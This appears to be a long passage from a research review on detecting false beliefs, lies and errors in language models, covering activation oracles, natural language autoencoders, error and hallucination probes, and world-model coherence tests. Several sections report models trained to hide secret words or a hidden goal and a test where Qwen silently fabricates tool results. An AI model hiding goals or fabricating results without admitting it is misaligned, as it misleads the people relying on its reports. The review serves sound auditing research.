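The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answered questions about a hidden system prompt. In others, it answered yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the tokens whose activations it had received. Karvonen and colleagues took all the training activations from the original model, then used the oracle, without training it further, on finetuned copies of that model.

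A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. It consists of a verbalizer, which writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor, which tries to recover the activation from the description alone. In the version that Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe, the reward for a description is

r = −2(1 − cos θ)

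where θ is the angle between the original activation and the reconstructed one. A perfect reconstruction scores 0 and a perpendicular one scores −2. This suits an open-ended search, because nobody has to ask about ovens for the description to mention them. But the reward measures only how much the description helps the reconstructor. It does not check that the description is true.

Auditors can also give an explainer the difference between two models' activations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked that the explainer could interpret such arithmetic by combining activations as in "king − man + woman". At the most informative position, the explainer named the expected fourth word ("queen" in this example) 80% to 87% of the time, and almost never named the subtracted word. When given differences between models, it found the secret word in most models trained to hide one. On models trained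 to give harmful advice, it did better than an investigator without access to activations but worse than the best comparison methods. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle matched the Patchscope-and-steering method on similar models, even though half of those models' finetuning data was ordinary chat. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the advice.

### More than the input text?

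Activations contain a lot of information about a model's input text. An explainer might therefore recover that text, infer a plausible answer from it, and appear to have read the model's thoughts.

To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues adapted an earlier test called PersonaQA. They finetuned models on biographies of 100 invented people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They then gave a finetuned model only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her favourite food. The sentence doesn't contain the answer, so the answer has to come from what the model learned.

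On the open-weight models, the trained oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35% of the time. So they extract some information beyond the text, but not much. The open-weight models themselves got over 80% right when the researchers asked them directly. The oracles' low scores may partly reflect how the models stored the facts, since the models did little better than chance when the same questions required a yes-or-no answer.

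The PersonaQA facts are the closest thing in these tests to sincerely held beliefs, because no one trained the models to hide them. For such beliefs, asking the model worked far better than reading its activations. Someone also had to ask the oracle about food specifically, which meant choosing the topic beforehand.

The secret-word models provide another check. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the most informative positions came before the user's message, where the text is the same for every prompt. The secret must therefore have come from finetuning.

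However, natural language autoencoders can get much of their reward by quoting the input text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a version that takes 12 neighbouring activations at once as input. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variation in activations. With the descriptions, the figure was about 80%.

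An explainer can also fail to mention something that is in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B that each hid a word, such as "leaf" or "moon". In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secrets and only 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word inside the failing oracles. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse all requests for the secret.

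This problem may also affect false beliefs from pretraining. An oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read and then trains on that model's activations, so such a belief is present throughout the oracle's training. Bersia and Gaintseva could compare their oracles with one trained before the secret existed. No such oracle exists for a pretraining belief, just as there is no earlier model to subtract. Nobody has tested whether these beliefs cause the same blind spots.

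### Latent knowledge, a misleading hint and a silent fabrication

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders to audit models before releasing them. According to Bazzani and Mossing, these autoencoders helped researchers find cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing built three tests around Qwen3-8B to measure how useful the autoencoders' descriptions are.

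The latent-knowledge test is about what a model has noticed but can't report, which is neither a lie nor an error. Qwen read blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English. The test measured whether the explainer's descriptions of Qwen's activations revealed the blogger's age, the book's period or the essayist's native language. As a baseline, Qwen was asked about the text directly, with 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen. The clues were in the text, so an auditor with a stronger model would have less need of the explainer.

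In the hint test, which is about error, Qwen received 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong answer in the last. Bazzani and Mossing used two groups of 438 cases in which Qwen got the last question wrong. In one group, Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly when they removed the square. In the other, it gave the same wrong answer with or without the square. A judge read a description of the activation at the last square and estimated the probability that the hint had caused the mistake.

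Removing the hint helps an auditor find the source of a wrong answer. If the mistake remains, it probably comes from the model's stored knowledge, and if it disappears, it comes from the prompt. The test can't show whether the square changed what Qwen believed or only what it answered.

The AUROC on this test rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds and then stopped improving. Giving the explainer activations from more layers and positions didn't help, though it improved results on most other tests. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. They point to a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which several kinds of explainer were no better than predictions made from the transcript alone at identifying whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An auditor who can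 run the model again can test the effect of the hint directly by removing it.

The fabrication test is about deception. It gave Qwen 62 tasks that required looking up records, citations or statuses, but a broken tool made them impossible to complete. Bazzani and Mossing kept the runs in which Qwen invented the missing value without admitting it. A judge then checked the descriptions for signs that Qwen knew the value was made up, such as the phrase "mock license records". When Qwen had not fabricated anything, the judge wrongly found such signs about 1% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare designs because the results varied too much between training runs.

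This method depends on the model representing its statement as made up, so a good result would not be evidence that an explainer can detect a false statement that the model believes.

### False statements from the explainer itself

Descriptions often contain invented details. When Qwen read an announcement from a Korean language programme giving out Cornell gift cards, for example, the description placed the event at UC Berkeley and then at Loyola in Chicago. An auditor looking for lies can ignore such errors, but one looking for false beliefs can't easily do so, because "Qwen thinks this is Berkeley" is the kind of finding the audit is for. Karvonen and colleagues report a similar problem with their activation oracles, which often guess wrong and give an answer even when they have little information.

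Bazzani and Mossing reduced the errors by adding 50 rounds of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate but somewhat reduced sensitivity to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. When they rewarded accuracy throughout training instead, the descriptions became vague.

The judge checked claims against the text and against continuations that Qwen might write. This could be a problem for studying flawed world models, because if an agent has misread its instructions, an accurate account of the misreading would contradict the text and the judge would mark the account as false. Training an explainer to avoid invented details might then teach it to correct the model's mistakes instead of reporting them. Bazzani and Mossing did not test this, and the effect may be small, since a model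 reads most web text correctly.

### Biases planted in clinical models

In medicine, a flawed world model could be a false association between a patient's background and the right treatment. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time. The biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient was a woman, to choose aggressive treatment if the patient was young, and to choose a low dose if the patient was Asian. For patients with the relevant trait, the training data gave only the biased answer choice, with no explanation. The data also included patients without the trait, so that the models would not give the biased answer to everyone.

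It is unclear whether these models believe anything false about women or Asian patients. They may only have learned which answer to pick, and the team did not test for belief the way Slocum and colleagues did.

The team audited 163 of these models. The auditor, Gemma 4 31B, started with ten cases in which the model had given the biased answer. These cases indicated that the problem might be a biased pattern in clinical answers. The auditor then had 15 turns to question the model and could use steering towards honesty, sparse autoencoder features or the Jacobian lens. A judge scored the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

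The auditor did best on race, then on sex, and worst on age. All three white-box tools helped with race, but steering lowered the average score for age by 0.21. The best predictor of success in audits without these tools was whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning (rank correlation 0.79). When it didn't, the auditor had to infer the bias from a pattern across patients.

The comparison method from the false-fact models would probably have failed here. Wang and colleagues applied Patchscope to the difference between each clinical model and the original Llama. In models trained on the clinical questions alone, about 1% or fewer of the resulting words related to the bias. For Minder and colleagues' models, the figure was 20% to 80% at the most revealing position. The clinical training was also narrow, but it taught the model to pick an answer rather than to write documents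 about one subject. How visible a planted flaw is therefore depends on how researchers planted it, which makes it harder to generalize from these results to flaws that nobody planted.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Narrow training can damage a model in ways that have little to do with the intended flaw. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, asked models 175 questions, 20 times each. They chose clear questions on which a sensible model should have a settled view, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. A judge sorted the 20 answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the spread is

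H = −Σ p_k log p_k

and e^H is the effective number of positions. A model that splits evenly between two incompatible answers has an H of 0.69 and an e^H of 2.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged an H of 0.06, or 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had finetuned to write insecure code scored 0.89, or about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. Another version had received training that other researchers reported gave it the persona of Adolf Hitler. It was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was. This looks more like a tendency to bring up Hitler whatever the question than a false belief about itself.

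These models had learned bad habits, personas or political slants, so the finding may not apply to planted false facts. The model trained on insecure code also lost 16 points on a maths test, so some of its contradictions may come from a general loss of ability. Still, an auditor who gets three different answers to one question has a warning sign that a stable misconception would not produce. A model that answers "450 °F" every time is a better stand-in for a sincere mistake than one whose answers vary, and a single average success rate does not distinguish the two.

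Adding unrelated data might make planted flaws more realistic. Graham and colleagues found that it brought two politically slanted models back to the consistency of the original GPT-4.1, and Minder and colleagues recommend it for hiding the traces in activations. Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. In all six of their comparisons, it made the models' written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. After one chat dataset, for example, 11.1% of reasoning traces used bullet lists, up from 1.5%. They prefer to move the finetuned weights part of the way back towards the original:

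W = (1 − q)·W_original + q·W_finetuned

In one age-bias model, q = 0.8 left the bias as strong as before while bringing the model's medical knowledge and reasoning style closer to the original's. The bias fell below the threshold at q = 0.6.

The evidence doesn't show that artificial damage to a model always makes its flaws easier to find. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among their own clinical models, those with the race bias showed it more clearly in the Jacobian lens if they had kept more medical knowledge, while those with the sex bias showed it less clearly if they had kept more of their chat ability. These are correlations, and other differences between the models may explain them, but they mean that a tool's score on damaged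 models could overestimate or underestimate how well it detects natural false beliefs.

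## Probes that predict when a model is about to be wrong

Researchers planted most of the false beliefs described so far, but error probes predict mistakes that ordinary models make on their own. Researchers label the training data by checking a model's answers against a reference, so the labels record whether each answer was correct, not whether it was honest.

In the bakery, where the oven is at 220 °C, an error probe should flag the reply "180 °C" whether the agent believes it or is lying. It should not flag "220 °C", even if the agent means it as a lie. Researchers need a thermometer to label the training examples, but not to run the trained probe. If the probe also worked on new questions, it could flag errors in answers that nobody has a reference to check against.

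A probe can predict errors only if the model's activations differ when it is about to be wrong. They might differ because the model assigns about equal probability to several answers, because it doesn't recognise a name in the question, or because the right answer is present in an earlier layer but never reaches the output.

*Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) describes early probes for whether a model has the knowledge a question requires. The researchers collected several answers to each question and called the question "known" if every answer was right and "unknown" if every answer was wrong. Linear probes predicted these labels accurately from the middle layers onwards. But "unknown" covers both a model that has no belief and guesses something different each time, and a model that has a false belief and gives the same wrong answer every time.

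Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes to predict Llama 3.1 8B's behavior, including its errors, from its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. On a mix of harmless and malicious requests, a probe for whether the model would refuse, which abstained when unsure, made a prediction for 83% of the prompts, and more than 90% of those predictions were right. But probes for whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong did little better than guessing. Ashok and May suspect that the model lacks the knowledge that would reveal the mistake.

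### A right digit behind a wrong sum

Arithmetic provides a clear case of a right answer that goes missing. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as 327 + 471 and read its activations at the equals sign. They trained one probe to predict the first digit that the model would write, and another to predict the first digit of the true sum. In the later layers, the activations for different digits lie roughly on a circle. One type of probe therefore projects the activation x onto a plane, using two learned vectors, and turns the angle into a digit:

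θ = atan2(w₁·x, w₂·x)  and  digit = 10θ / 2π

An angle of half a turn, for example, gives 5.

Both probes were right more than 90% of the time in the last layers. The model's own answer was wrong in half of the examples, so even if all the mistakes of the probe for the correct digit fell in that half, it would still have read the right digit in about 80% of them. A detector can predict an error whenever the two probes disagree. This detector and similar ones reached accuracies above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing.

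Sun and colleagues also tested word problems that require only addition, with the model writing each step as an equation. Error detectors reached 80–90% accuracy in the late layers. Detectors trained only on plain sums did nearly as well on these problems, at up to 85%.

A probe might get the right digit by doing the addition itself, since the activations also contain the two numbers. To check this, the team trained probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, and these probes were 88% to 100% accurate. If the probes were adding, they should also have been able to predict the sum at layer 5, but they could do so only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model does not fully use. The check isn't decisive, because a small probe might be able to read the numbers in the form they take at layer 5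 but not add them.

The model usually did not correct the errors that the detector found. When the detector flagged a step, the team told the model the step looked suspicious and asked it to try again. At best, this corrected 21 of the 178 real errors (11.8%). With most wordings, the model kept its answer in all 22 false alarms.

These errors are slips, since the prompt contains everything the model needs. If an agent says that bread bakes at 400 °C because it learned this in training, there may be no better answer at any layer for a probe to find.

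### The right item on the list

An agent that confuses the sensors of two ovens also has the right information in its context, but attaches it to the wrong oven. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studied a simple version of this mistake in 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt gave eight nouns an action word each as their task, then added 64 random tokens and a question about one noun's task. The pairs changed with every prompt, so the models could not rely on stored knowledge.

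A probe could sometimes read the right task from a model's activations even when the model answered wrongly. Across 14 of the 16 models, the probe's median accuracy on these wrong trials was 0.29, compared with 0.125 for picking one of the eight tasks at random. The other two models made too few errors to measure. Accuracy ranged from 0.08 in the weakest model to 0.65 in OPT-1.3B.

A probe could score above 0.125 without reading any of the pairings, for example by picking the most recent task. The team therefore kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's answer followed the noun about half the time on average, so it was reading at least some of the pairings.

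To turn this into an alarm, Ravulapalli and colleagues compared the probe's answer with the model's. If q is the probe's confidence, the score is

c = q if the two answers agree, and c = −q if they disagree

A low score suggests an error. The score's AUROC was 0.079 higher on average than that of the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence alone added only 0.003, which makes sense because a probe may be confident and right on a question that the model gets wrong. But the entropy of the model's output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, did nearly as well without a probe. The disagreement score's advantage over entropy was 0.025, with a 95% interval from −0.025 to 0.078. Someone who only wants to know when the model is likely to be wrong may therefore gain little from reading the activations on this task.

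The probe was more useful for correcting answers. When the team steered the activations towards the probe's answer, accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by an average of 17 percentage points, but between 3% and 36% of the answers that had been right became wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering failed to correct hallucinations even though probes could detect them. Steering may have worked on the list task because the right answer was in the prompt, but the two studies also used different steering methods.

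The result did not hold when a later instruction replaced a noun's task. In that case, the probe's accuracy on wrong trials was close to the baseline. This is a serious limit for studying agents, because an oven agent mostly has to track things that change, such as which tray is in which oven.

### A corrupted step that predicts nothing

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a model that represents a flaw in its context will also answer incorrectly because of it. They used arithmetic problems with two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, such as a number off by one or ten times too large. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one both with and without extended reasoning.

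A linear probe distinguished the corrupted conversations from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case, and it still scored above 0.91 on kinds of error left out of its training. But the same probe could not predict whether the corruption would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. Its AUROC on that task was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

This is compatible with the addition results because the probes were trained on different labels. Sun and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether the digit the model was about to write was right. Goel and colleagues trained theirs to detect a wrong number earlier in the conversation, and a probe trained on the final answers might have predicted them better. The models also solved only 13–31% of the problems even without any corruption, and an answer that was wrong in both versions did not count as a failure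 caused by the corruption.

The finding still shows that a detector can be very accurate about a model's context but useless for predicting what the model will do. When the models were made to redo the step before the one the probe had flagged, the probe fired on 32–39% of the conversations, down from 96–100%, but the answers became no more accurate. The models' wording didn't help predict errors either. Without extended reasoning, none of the four models hedged in any of its 258 responses.

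### Invented names in long answers

Most early work on hallucinations (plausible but false output) used short questions with one answer, but a long answer may mix dozens of true and false details. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them (*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, 2025).

They asked models for detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and published references. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported or not. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 84% of them. In a test on text with deliberate errors, Claude caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

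The probe gives every token i a probability pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b), where σ is the logistic function that deception probes also use. But not every token of a false detail is false. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. The team therefore trained on the highest probability within each entity s, using the loss

−log(max pᵢ) if the entity is invented, and −log(1 − max pᵢ) if it is real

With this loss, the probe has to give a high score to only one token of an invented entity, but a low score to every token of a real one. The team mostly used an ordinary loss on every token early in training, then gradually shifted to this one.

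The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The team trained the adapter together with the probe.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on general topics | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long answers on medicine | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
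| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes reliable enough for practical use. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the best probe caught 72% of the invented ones in long answers on general topics. In another test, the team stopped the model and made it say "I don't know" when the probe's score got too high. Reducing hallucinations by a meaningful amount also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

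The focus on entities also leaves out many errors, such as "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", which is false even though Obama and Chicago are both real. Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes had some training on these errors, but they were not the main target.

### From one subject or model to another

These probes were not trained on the medical and maths problems, so the scores suggest a signal that is not tied to one subject. Probes trained on long answers also worked on trivia questions, losing less than 0.05 in AUROC on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained on trivia transferred less well, scoring about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

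*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found much worse transfer. The researchers trained classifiers on selected neurons in five models, using one of six subjects at a time. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the training subject and 0.563 on the others. The difference from Obeso and colleagues' result may come from using selected neurons instead of all the activations at a layer, or from training on a single subject instead of a broad mixture. A probe trained on one subject might also learn which topics within that subject the model is bad at, which wouldn't help it on other subjects.

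Some benchmarks make detectors look better than they are. *PARALLAX* (2026) gives the example of MedHallu, a medical dataset of answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote while it could see the reference answer. A detector can score well on MedHallu by picking up how closely a text agrees with the reference, which would not help with answers a model writes by itself.

Obeso and colleagues also ran probes on text that a different model had written. The AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on text from the probe's own model, and probes on larger models did better. Some of the signal must therefore come from the text itself or from what the reading model knows, rather than from doubt inside the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) deliberately uses the activations of a separate observer model to detect unsupported claims in text based on source documents.

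This result is promising for detecting flawed world models, because a second model that holds the correct belief could catch a sincere error in the first. But the second model is a reference that may itself be wrong. Two models trained on much the same web pages may share a misconception, and a probe on the second would have no basis for flagging it.

### Familiar associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it associates with the subject, which may be true or false. Obama and Chicago often appear together in training text, which helps a model with questions about his career but may lead it to give Chicago as his birthplace. A model that has learned nothing about a Brenda Johnston has no such association, so it guesses, and its activations look different.

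The team gave 12,293 prompts like "Barack Obama was born in the city of" to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the attention that carries information from the subject's name to later tokens. If this changed the model's output more than it did for the average correct answer, they classed the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

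They then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama.

| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The sorting method partly determines the attention result, because an error counted as associated only if attention mattered about as much as it did for a correct answer. That doesn't directly explain why the probes on activations also did so much worse. Even a score of 0.69 is above chance, so associated errors seem to leave some detectable sign. The models were also small, and the prompts only asked for single facts.

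Associated errors were most common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most views, the figures were 14% and 34%, so about three in ten errors were associated errors, which are hard to detect.

The same difference appeared when Llama was trained to refuse questions. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, slightly below the 29.5% for questions it had answered correctly.

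Ravulapalli and colleagues point out that recall can't explain everything that probes find. Every prompt they used had new pairs of nouns and tasks, so a model had no stored association to recall.

### The same wrong answer every time

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, shows why a confident mistake is hard to detect. To compute it, researchers sample several answers to one question and group those that mean the same thing, so "220 °C" and "428 °F" count as one answer. They then calculate the spread H over these groups with the formula Graham and colleagues used for contradictory answers.

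Suppose a tester asks the bakery agent ten times how hot the oven should be for bread. If the agent answers 220 °C five times, 200 °C three times and 400 °C twice, H is 1.03, a sign that it is guessing. If it answers 400 °C all ten times, H is 0, the same as for an agent that was right every time. Semantic entropy misses a stable false belief because it measures only the variance part of the earlier split of error into bias and variance, and the error from such a belief is all bias.

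Researchers have also trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the activations for a single answer, which avoids having to sample several. These probes have the same limit as semantic entropy itself, because they are trained to predict it. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that Llama's output had low entropy for associated errors as well as for correct answers, and that detectors based on the consistency of several answers struggled to tell the two apart.

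An error probe gets its labels from a reference, so in principle it can detect more than uncertainty. A developer who found that the agent was wrong about bread could add those answers to the training data, and the probe might learn to flag answers about bread. But the developer would already know about that mistake. The probe can reveal an unknown false belief only if the activations for that belief share some feature with those for errors in the training data. Guesses about unfamiliar names seem to have a good deal in common. Firmly held false beliefs may have nothing in common except being false, and models trained on a single planted falsehood showed no more internal doubt about it than about true statements.

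### Lies and honest mistakes in the same test

No one seems to have published a test of a deception probe on honest mistakes, or of an error probe on lies. This may be partly because many researchers have not distinguished mistakes from lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) claims that most earlier work conflates hallucination with intentional deception, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks that confuse a lack of knowledge with lying. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's influential 2023 paper is titled *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, but their classifier learned to distinguish true statements from false ones.

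Two recent studies come close to the missing test. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports that a probe for deceptive intent gives much the same output for a model that believes its harmful conduct is right as for an honest model. However, that belief is a moral one rather than a factual one that someone could check.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) includes a model organism that has a hidden goal when it serves enterprise customers but not when it serves free users. Its denials of the goal are therefore lies to enterprise customers but true for free users. A deception probe separated the denials from other answers that were honest with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.745 for free users. This suggests that the probe responded mostly to lying, though it also scored honest denials as somewhat deceptive. Because those denials were true as well as honest, the result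 doesn't show how the probe would score a sincere error.

The detectors for sums and lists raise an alarm when the answer that a probe reads from the activations differs from the answer the model gives. A lie can produce the same mismatch, for example if the agent represents the oven's temperature as 220 °C but replies "180 °C". Such a detector might therefore flag lies as well as slips, but miss an agent that mistakenly believes the oven is at 180 °C. To test this, researchers would need to compare identical false replies from models that believe them and models that know they are false.

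## Testing whether a model's world model is coherent

Error probes and truth probes test one statement at a time. To find contradictions, researchers have to test many beliefs together and check whether they could all be true in the same world. They have mostly done this with board games and street maps, because they know the rules of those worlds completely. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small networks that learned from one kind of data.

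### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Othello-GPT is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It received only the names of squares, such as C5 and D6, without the rules or a picture of the board.

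After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when researchers removed about a quarter of all possible games from the training data by leaving out one of the four opening moves, so the model had not simply memorised games.

The team then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes that were small two-layer networks misclassified only 1.7% at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained Othello-GPT.

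The network might not use what a probe can read, so the team also edited the activations. They chose one square and changed its colour to get an altered board B′. They then repeatedly adjusted the activation x so that the probe would report B′:

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

Here p(x) is the probe's reading, L measures how far that reading is from B′, and α is the step size. The network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so the network was using the board information that the probe reads.

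Later studies supported this result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. The models learned similar features of the board, and the paper reported up to 99% accuracy in matching features to the board without supervision.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria for deciding whether a network has learned and uses a world model. Its example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if it first converts the image into a simpler representation, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, and then computes the command from that representation alone. The paper adds conditions to exclude cases where such a representation follows trivially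 from the data or the task.

A model's world model may be incoherent even when a probe and an edit both succeed. Players can often reach the same Othello position by different orders of moves, and a coherent model should make the same predictions whichever order was used. A probe's average accuracy over many positions doesn't test this consistency.

### A predictor that ignores the board

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a test that applies to worlds describable as a deterministic finite automaton. This is a finite list of states with a rule that, for every state and move, either gives the next state or rejects the move as illegal. Examples include Othello, where the states are board positions, and driving through a city.

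A model has recovered the automaton that describes its world if, in every state, the next moves it treats as possible are exactly the legal ones. Earlier researchers therefore scored models by how often their top prediction was legal. But a model can predict a legal move almost every time and still be missing a substantial part of the automaton.

Vafa and colleagues show this with a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for n discs, until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to play in a full column. Suppose a predictor gives every column a probability of 1/7, regardless of the earlier moves.

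With n = 1,000, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, and it is full at only one of these 1,001 heights. The share of boards with no full column is therefore

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

On all of these boards, every move the predictor might choose is legal, so the predictor passes the usual test more than 99% of the time even though it contains no information about the board.

### Compression and distinction

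A better test follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In an automaton with no redundant states, for any two different states, some sequence of moves, possibly a long one, is legal from one and illegal from the other. Suppose boards A and B are identical except that column 1 has room for four more discs on A and three more on B. No single move distinguishes them, but the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 is legal on A and illegal on B.

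To measure this, let W be the real world and m the model. Let s₁ and s₂ be sequences of moves that lead to states q₁ and q₂, respectively.

- L_W(q) is the set of sequences that are legal from state q.
- L_m(s) is the set of sequences that the model accepts after history s, which means that it gives every move in them a probability above a small threshold, such as 0.01.
- B_W(q₁, q₂) is the boundary between the two states. It contains the sequences that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, each ending at the first move that makes the difference. B_m(s₁, s₂) is the same thing for the model, using the sequences it accepts after each history.

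Vafa and colleagues then compute two scores, where "\" means "but not in":

recall = |B_W(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B_W(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L_W(q₁) \ L_W(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of the real distinctions between two states that the model makes, and precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are real. The Connect-4 predictor accepts every sequence after both histories, so it makes no distinctions and its recall is 0.

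The distinction test uses pairs of different states and reports both scores. The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as the same discs dropped in a different order. Since there is no real difference to find, precision is 1 if the model treats the two histories alike and 0 if it doesn't.

Nobody can check every possible continuation, so in most of the compression tests the team sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked whether the model rejected any of them after the other history. Sampling will miss some failures, so the reported score is an upper bound.

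### Three taxi drivers in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed a start and a destination, followed by turns such as north or south-west. The real map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with the distances altered to imitate traffic, and one from random walks through the streets.

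All three models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were legal, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

| Training rides | Legal next turn | Position probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
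| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could read the taxi's position from the activations at least 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection and the taxi had the same destination, the first two models treated the routes alike only 5–10% of the time. The random-walk model could tell different states apart almost perfectly, but it failed to recognise identical ones in half the tests.

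The team also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be legal without one. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that headed east, and others that would need flyovers. To test whether random errors could explain this, the team inserted them into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

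The weakness showed when the models had to handle detours. When the team replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of legal routes fell from 99% to 66%. With 10% of turns replaced, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model was much more robust, and 51% of its routes were still legal with 75% of turns replaced.

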